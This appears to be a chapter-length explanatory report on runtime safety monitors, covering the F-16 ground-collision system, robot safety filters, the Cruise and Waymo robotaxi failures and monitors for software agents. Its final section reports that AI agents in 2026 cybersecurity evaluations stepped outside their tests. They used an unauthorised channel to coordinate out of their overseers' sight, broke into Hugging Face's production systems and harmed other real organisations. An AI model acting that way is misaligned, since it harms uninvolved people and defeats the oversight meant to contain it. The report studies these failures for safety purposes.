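*C*_S = {*x* : starting from *x*, the backup controller keeps the state in *C*_A at all later times}

Suppose the primary controller asks for the command *u*_des. The monitor uses a model *F* to predict the next state, *F*(*x*, *u*_des), and the switch applies this rule:

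- If *F*(*x*, *u*_des) is in *C*_S, carry out *u*_des.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup command *u*_b.

If the system starts in *C*_S and the model *F* is accurate, the system stays in *C*_S however badly the primary controller behaves. At each step, either the monitor has confirmed that the next state is in *C*_S, or the backup controller acts and keeps the system there.

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. There are two main ways to build the monitor. Engineers can calculate *C*_S in advance, which makes the check fast, but for complicated systems they usually have to use a set much smaller than the true one, so the monitor makes unnecessary interventions. Or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check whether it ends safely, which takes more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction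 of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off between computing power and caution in current designs.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back to the primary controller. If it does this as soon as the state looks safe, a faulty primary controller may immediately cause another emergency, and control would flip back and forth. Many systems therefore complete the recovery before returning control.

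### A robot that has to stop

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at *v* = 2 m/s and can brake at *a* = 2 m/s². Its braking distance is

*v*² / 2*a* = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m.

The robot also covers *v* × *t* metres during the reaction time *t*, before the brakes engage. The stop must therefore begin when the distance to the wall is still at least *vt* + *v*²/2*a*:

| | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
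|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | 1.5 s | 3 m | 1 m | 4 m |
| Automatic monitor | 0.05 s | 0.1 m | 1 m | 1.1 m |

The monitor lets the robot work almost 3 metres closer to the wall. But a faster monitor can't shorten the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed and is 4 metres at 4 m/s.

The calculation also depends on how hard the robot can brake. If a wet floor halves its deceleration to 1 m/s², a robot whose monitor acts 1.1 metres from the wall will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. To allow for wet floors, engineers would have to set the threshold at 2.1 metres, and the robot would lose a metre of working space even when the floor is dry.

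A fixed-wing aircraft needs a state that it can maintain while flying, such as circling at a safe height, because it can't stay where it is as a stationary robot can.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The best-documented case of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots by taking control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force began installing the system in September 2014.

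In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger and radioed "two recover" three times, but only the unconscious student could carry out the instruction. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

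The system repeats the following steps throughout the flight. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, gives the details of the first two:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g and a straight climb.
2. It collects ground heights from a stored digital map. It sorts them by distance from the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the terrain ahead.
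3. If the predicted recovery path touches this profile, with a safety buffer added, the autopilot carries out the recovery.
4. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain. The pilot can also end the manoeuvre at any time, as Fabara (2012) reports in *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

The system simulates the recovery as well as the current course, because a pilot may dive steeply on purpose and still have plenty of room to pull up. A fixed minimum height would interrupt such dives. Popular Science reports that in two rescues over Nevada in 2020, Auto GCAS activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

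### Limiting needless activations

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot's mission, and their third was to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, which removes its protection. During development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would consider an automatic recovery needless. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still avoided the ground, and from the results they derived a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with more time than that to spare, an alert pilot may still have been about to pull up, and if it acts too late to clear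 the ground, the aircraft crashes. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when an abrupt climb could cause an accident.

The monitor can be wrong as well. If the navigation system gave a false attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Integrity checks therefore look for failed components and implausible data, and they block the recovery when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without automatic protection. A fault test of such a monitor has to cover both a recovery that starts on false data and a recovery that is blocked by a false alarm from the integrity checks.

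### Flight tests and the record of saves

Skoog's test plan had crews fly aircraft toward mountains after engineers had simulated every run. The first flights left at least 4 seconds in which the crew could still react if the automatic recovery failed. Later runs reduced this margin to 3, then 2, then 1.5 seconds, but the reductions stopped earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. A control room watched altitude, speed and dive angle and could call an abort. The plan measured the margin in seconds because the same height leaves much less time in a fast, steep dive than in a shallow one.

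*AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, 2010) reports 103 flights and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in the test phase that ended in October 2010. Fabara gives more than 2,000 recoveries for what seems to be the same project. The tests included low flights over desert and mountains to check for needless activations, because a system that passes every collision test could still be too intrusive to use.

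Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and has an interest in the count, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's tallies are similar. The slightly lower figures in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, may just be older. Cases with an unconscious pilot are strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because nobody else was there to pull up. It is harder to know whether a conscious pilot would have recovered in time.

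The count of saves doesn't measure how often the system fails, because it leaves out equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying an undamaged aircraft into terrain. To check that figure, investigators would need to list every such crash since 2014 and find out whether the aircraft had the system, whether it was on, and whether it activated. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, but installation had just begun, so their aircraft may not have had the system.

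Comparing with the past is also difficult. The Air Force had 34 of these F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 crashes a year. A fall since then could partly reflect fewer flying hours or better training. Still, the official forecast in 2012 was that Auto GCAS would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, and the reported number of people saved is already higher than that.

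### Machine-learning pilots in the X-62A

The US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can carry experimental flight software. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents had earlier won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots, but without learning the rules for combat training or the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

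The first X-62A tests began in December 2022 and used algorithms from four teams (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The agents now had to respect flight safety and training rules. The tests also had protections that did not depend on the agent: fail-safes, according to Breaking Defense, and safety pilots on board who could disengage the AI independently, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots never had to do so in the dogfights.

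That record is encouraging but small. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in total. Even if all 21 were independent and none involved a takeover, they would rule out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight.

The safety pilots also had little time in the closest encounters. AVweb describes exchanges at 1,200 miles an hour with the other aircraft less than half a mile away. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft would cover half a mile in 1.5 seconds, which is the human supervisor's reaction time in the robot example. A safety pilot can respond to an agent that gradually goes wrong, but probably not to a sudden turn towards the other aircraft at that distance.

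The Air Force is using the results to develop Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 it expected to field more than a thousand within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Two prototypes first flew in 2025. These aircraft have no safety pilot on board, so they depend more heavily on automatic protection.

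### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM has turned runtime assurance into a route towards certification through its standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft, but the second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft more generally. The second edition applies when a developer wants to use a complex function, such as a neural network, that does not meet the usual aerospace software standards.

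The developer has to define the safe boundaries and establish which hazards the protection covers. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The AI Standards Hub lists these points in its summary of the 2021 edition's scope. In effect, the developer gives the aviation authority evidence that the parts around the neural network keep the aircraft's behaviour within bounds, rather than having to prove that the network itself does.

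F3269 also allows several recovery functions in one aircraft, for example one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to avoid no-fly zones. A function that works perfectly alone may still conflict with another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that handles the most critical danger first, so it might enter a no-fly zone while climbing to avoid a mountain. Testers therefore need scenarios that activate two recovery functions at the same time.

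### Safety monitors on learned robot controllers

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the sugar cube in the cup", and produces movements for a robot. Developers can't verify such a model, just as they can't verify a neural network in an aircraft. Runtime assurance seems well suited to it because the monitor doesn't depend on how the model works.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a related method on a robot arm that had to complete a task without disturbing a nearby object. A filter makes the smallest change to each command that should keep the arm clear of the object, rather than switching to a backup controller. It models the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the object as another, and tracks the object with a camera. Each check takes about 2 milliseconds, while the model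 controlling the arm needs 177 milliseconds to produce its next ten movements.

In simulation, with 624 runs for each of six patterns of object movement, the average results were:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The object was disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| The robot touched the object and disturbed it | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| The robot completed the task | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| The robot completed the task without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |

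On a physical arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

The filter helps, but its failure rate would be unacceptable if the object were a person's hand. Perception errors explain some of the failures. When the object made one long movement, the filter reduced disturbances from 46% to 22%, and to 18% when Agarwal gave it the object's exact shape and motion. In six of 624 runs, the system identified the wrong object and protected that one instead. The 18% that remained with perfect information had other causes. For instance, the filter did not cover the upper arm and elbow, and it only approximates how the rest of the arm moves when the gripper does.

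The robot also lacks the verified backup that Simplex requires. When the filter can't find an acceptable command, it lets the model's original command through. The F-16 equivalent would be returning control to an unconscious pilot because the recovery calculation had failed. Stopping the arm would often be better, though a moving person could still run into it.

A filter that acts often can disrupt the model it protects. Auto GCAS should almost never intervene, but Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all movement commands. In Agarwal's tests with a stationary object, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the object but failed the task rose from 1.5% to about 22%. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that corrections can push a robot into situations unlike those in its training demonstrations, and proposes more varied demonstrations to prepare the model for corrections.

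Users may also want to state a safety rule in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters to follow such rules. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on some tasks when the filters had to work from images without being told where the obstacles were. A monitor that works from images depends on a learned model's perception, so it and the controller it supervises can misjudge the same scene.

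### Why emails, purchases and databases are harder

The F-16's monitor relies on a few measurable quantities, physics that predicts them several seconds ahead, and a manoeuvre that restores safety. A monitor for an agent that sends emails or changes databases rarely has all three. Rules that block particular commands, such as those in the PocketOS section, are useful, but they don't define which states of the outside world are safe.

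For purchases, a budget comes closest. The state is the money already committed, and the backup is to refuse the order. The switch accepts a new order only if

confirmed orders + orders with an unknown outcome + new order ≤ budget.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a budget of 2,000 euros, 1,700 euros of confirmed orders and one 200-euro order whose confirmation never arrived. The software should refuse another 200-euro order, because the total could reach 2,100 euros. This guarantees that the shop stays within its budget if every order goes through the software and the prices are correct. It doesn't prevent the agent from buying tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. The software could prevent that only if the state it checks included what the kitchen needs, and there may be no written record of that.

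An aircraft gets closer to the ground over several seconds, so Auto GCAS can activate at the last moment, but a single request can delete a database. The monitor has to allow or block the request before it goes out, and the same command may be harmless on a test volume but ruinous on a live one. A delay before permanent deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, leaves some time to intervene. The hours remaining are then equivalent to the robot's remaining distance to the wall.

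Emails are harder still, because whether a message does harm depends on what the recipient already knows and does next, and no reliable model predicts that. Software can hold each message for ten minutes, but a person or program must still recognise the harmful ones. Refusing to send is not always a safe backup either. If the agent has ordered 6,000 napkins by mistake, an email cancelling the order may be the only way to stop the delivery, and a monitor that blocks the email makes the loss more likely.

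## Driverless cars when the fallback or the remote helper fails

A car, unlike an aircraft, can stop, so a driverless car that can no longer drive normally falls back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over. The industry calls the result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal. Many operators also use remote assistance, in which staff at a distant centre view the car's camera feeds and respond to its requests for help.

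Two incidents in San Francisco show how these protections can fail. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along the road as it pulled over without waiting for remote staff. In December 2025, cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to respond.

### The Cruise crash second by second

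Cruise (2024) published a redacted crash analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. The time when remote staff connected comes from Koopman, who combined several timelines.

| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal | 5.5 mph |
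| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
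| Within 5 | Remote staff connect | Moving |
| 5.8 | Its software detects a problem with the wheels and starts to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that people need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. The software could have avoided the collision by braking 0.78 seconds before it. Exponent also writes that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with its 0.78-second figure, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the car would have had to brake.

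### A fallback that worked as designed

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software instead registered a side impact, which led to an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic.

The software had the wrong position for the pedestrian and the wrong edge for the lane. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had tracked just before. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre could have ended, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to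 stop.

After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so recognising her as a person would not have helped.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. (By Avižienis and colleagues' broader definition, the map error is a fault.) Its account suggests what the car would have done with either piece of information corrected:

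| | Lane edge correct on the map | Lane edge wrong on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Software registers a frontal impact | Emergency stop, and the car stays put | Emergency stop, and the car stays put |
| Software registers a side impact | The car is already in an acceptable place, so it probably stays put | The car drives on |

The two faults were dangerous only in combination, so a tester who injected them one at a time would probably have seen the car remain stationary both times.

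A separate check ended the dragging. The trapped pedestrian held back the car, one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software stopped the car. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked because it relied on wheel speeds and did not need her location.

### Why the remote staff could not prevent it

The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds before it started to pull over. Remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Exponent puts a typical driver's response to an obvious hazard at 1.5 seconds. If a worker had connected at 5 seconds and responded that fast, the command to stop would have come at 6.5 seconds, after the software had started to stop the car. A worker who connected sooner might have shortened the dragging but could not have prevented it.

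Koopman argues that the car should have stayed where it was until remote staff had assessed the situation, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists this as a way to avoid the dragging. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Here, blocking a lane would have done little harm compared with dragging the pedestrian. When emergency crews arrived, they asked Cruise to keep the car still while they freed her.

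The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Remote staff had seen and heard the collision, yet Cruise's response team first classified it as minor. An engineer sent the first company-wide message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning.

### The recall and the end of Cruise

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In November, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over when it should stay still. NHTSA quotes Cruise's warning that this could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said it had developed an update that fixed the problem,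 according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters worse. At the first meetings, its staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found no intention to mislead. Cruise later ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

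### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

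*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. These stops may overlap with the 7,000 crossings, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed would count in both. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections and says Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its global fleet. Cyprus Mail puts that fleet at just over 2,500 cars, which works out to about one worker for every 36 cars.

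The overload also delayed people trying to report stuck cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to hotline calls (SFCTA, the county's transport authority).

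Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo was still serving the city at 4 p.m. At 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6, and at 8:24 the chief executive reported that all the locations the mayor had sent were clear.

The accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the remote staff at all. CBS News says the mobile network failed and cut the cars off, while Waymo mentions only the flood of requests. Both may have happened in different places. Extra staff can't help a car that has no connection, so the remedy depends on the cause.

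Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. A car that merely pauses in a busy intersection may be a hazard to everyone else.

### How a rare request becomes an overload

Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, and each request takes one minute, so the workers can answer 600 requests an hour. (Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*; the other numbers are invented.) On a normal day, each car asks for help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. If the cars ask independently, more than ten requests arrive in the same minute only about once a day, so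 hardly any car has to wait.

Then the power fails across the city. Each moving car now meets 20 dark lights an hour and asks for confirmation at one in ten, or twice an hour. At first, the 800 cars send requests at a rate of 1,600 an hour, and the workers fall behind. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars that are still moving ask for only as much help as the workers can give. If *Q* is the number of waiting cars, this happens when

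2 × (800 − *Q*) = 600, so *Q* = 500.

Each request then takes 500/600 of an hour, or 50 minutes. More than 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. The example is optimistic in that it ignores the traffic jams that waiting cars cause.

The same calculation shows how much different remedies help:

| Change | Cars waiting once the queue is stable | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 minutes |
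| Twice as many remote workers | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Half the fleet leaves the road before the queue forms | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Cars ask at one dark light in 40 | Fewer than 10 | About a minute |

Having cars request help less often works best, because 800 cars then send only 400 requests an hour. Waymo chose this kind of remedy when it announced an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. But people then check fewer crossings, including some where a check would have prevented a mistake. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and further training for first responders.

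Cars still stalled after these changes. Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The holiday crowds may have caused a different kind of overload than the power cut did. Later that month, a federal lawmaker took up proposed standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

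### Simulated faults, altered replays and fleet drills

Testers can inject faults into a simulated car's sensors, map and connection to remote staff. For the Cruise crash, they would hide a person from the laser sensors just before impact and move the edge of the lane on the map, separately and then together. With 20 such faults, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three. Testers can run all of these in a simulator, though very few will occur on the road.

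To test remote assistance, a tester can delay the remote helper's answer by five seconds or five minutes, withhold it, or cut the connection. In each case the car should move to a place where it does not block traffic, if there is one. A late answer can also be a silent fault. If the helper confirms that an intersection is clear and the message arrives a minute later, the car has to check again before it moves.

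Testers can also replay a recorded crash with one detail changed, as AgentCheck does with tool replies. Once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the recording no longer matches what the simulated car's sensors would detect, so a simulator has to generate the rest.

A crash on 8 May 2026 would make a good test case. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car blog's summary of Waymo's recall filing, a police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The Cruise car had also lost track of somebody it had seen moments earlier. Testers could vary what hides the officer and for how long, and check whether the car still obeys the signal.

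Neither method tests the people in the control room. For that, a company can hold a fleet-wide drill, in which it sends its remote centre simulated requests at the rate a city-wide power cut would produce. The drill should measure:

- how long cars wait for an answer, and how many can pull over without one;
- how long it takes managers to pause the service, and who has the authority to do so;
- how long a city dispatcher waits on the hotline while the cars' requests are piling up;
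- whether staff call the emergency services when a camera shows an injured person.

Cruise had written a plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. Koopman therefore recommends regular practice. After the power cut, he told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure (Cyprus Mail). An earthquake drill would have to disable the mobile network and block some roads as well as turn off the traffic lights.

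### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

ISO 21448 is an international standard covering dangers that arise in cars when nothing has broken. It calls the underlying weaknesses functional insufficiencies. The developer must identify these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk, and test known hazardous scenarios. The developer must then search for unknown ones, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the cars in use. Koopman applies the term functional insufficiency to the Cruise crash. The software located an impact using sensors that could not detect objects close to the car, and a person lying just in front of the car triggered this weakness.

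UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. The standard lists topics the argument must cover and requires an independent assessment, but does not prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. If a company claimed that remote staff answer within 30 seconds, an assessor could ask whether the evidence includes a day when the whole fleet needs help. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

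### Why miles driven say little about rare combinations

The 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. By the rule of three, that many miles without such an injury ruled out only rates above about 0.6 per million miles, even if conditions and software had never changed. If a dangerous combination of faults occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet has a 61% chance of driving five million miles without encountering it. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would encounter it every five weeks on average.

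Driving more miles does little to test how cars handle a fault that affects all of them at once. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles before the power cut, but 800 cars in one city all experience the same power cut. If a city has a power cut that large once every ten years on average, a company that has operated there for two years has an 82% chance of never having had one there, however many cars it runs.

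Miles driven are better evidence about common crashes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The article adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail as they did during the power cut, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anyone.

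### Waymo's recalls up to November 2026

Cars in a fleet share their software, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all. Waymo's recalls since the power cut have each covered thousands of vehicles:

- In spring 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)).
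- In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which one drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)). It kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.
- In November it issued two recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and the other for the failure to obey officers directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies gives 4,488 vehicles for each.

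Waymo's cars had returned to freeways by the autumn and, despite earlier recalls, again entered construction zones. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

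Waymo updated its software in late 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. To test such a fix, engineers need to replay the reported incidents with a different street layout, bus position or child's path, since updated software can handle every recorded incident correctly and still fail when these details change.

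## Tests that reached real systems: the evaluation incidents of 2026

Testing an agent is safe only if its mistakes stay inside the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. The tests measured how well agents can break into computer systems, so the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have. This left the test environment and the people monitoring it as the main protection.

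### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model and had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws.

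The technical report by OpenAI gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised communication channel and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to open a security incident |
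| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about agents' activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the research model |

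The best independent estimate of the scale comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. Activity peaked on 11 July.

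These counts are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the activity.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions by the attacking agents. The record runs from 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and it starts that early because it includes preparations on other companies' systems. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, but neither step takes back copied data.

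### When somebody could have known

Someone at OpenAI knew about this kind of behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know about the channel or what it meant that agents were communicating.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and concerned the same benchmark. Responders found the source, so a faster alarm would not have helped. The failure was in deciding how to respond. The staff had less reason for concern than hindsight suggests, because the alert was about activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Still, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some signals could have led to an earlier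 response.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the attack's last recorded action, too late to have ended the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded that week, but many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, so it is unclear how much its response helped end the attack. Agents remained active on OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

During the response, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it.

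### Months without an alert at Anthropic

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

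Anthropic found the evidence within about a day of looking, though it had been in the transcripts for up to three months. The company had usually run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after evaluations. Even a daily review of every transcript would have been too slow for one incident, in which a malicious software package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

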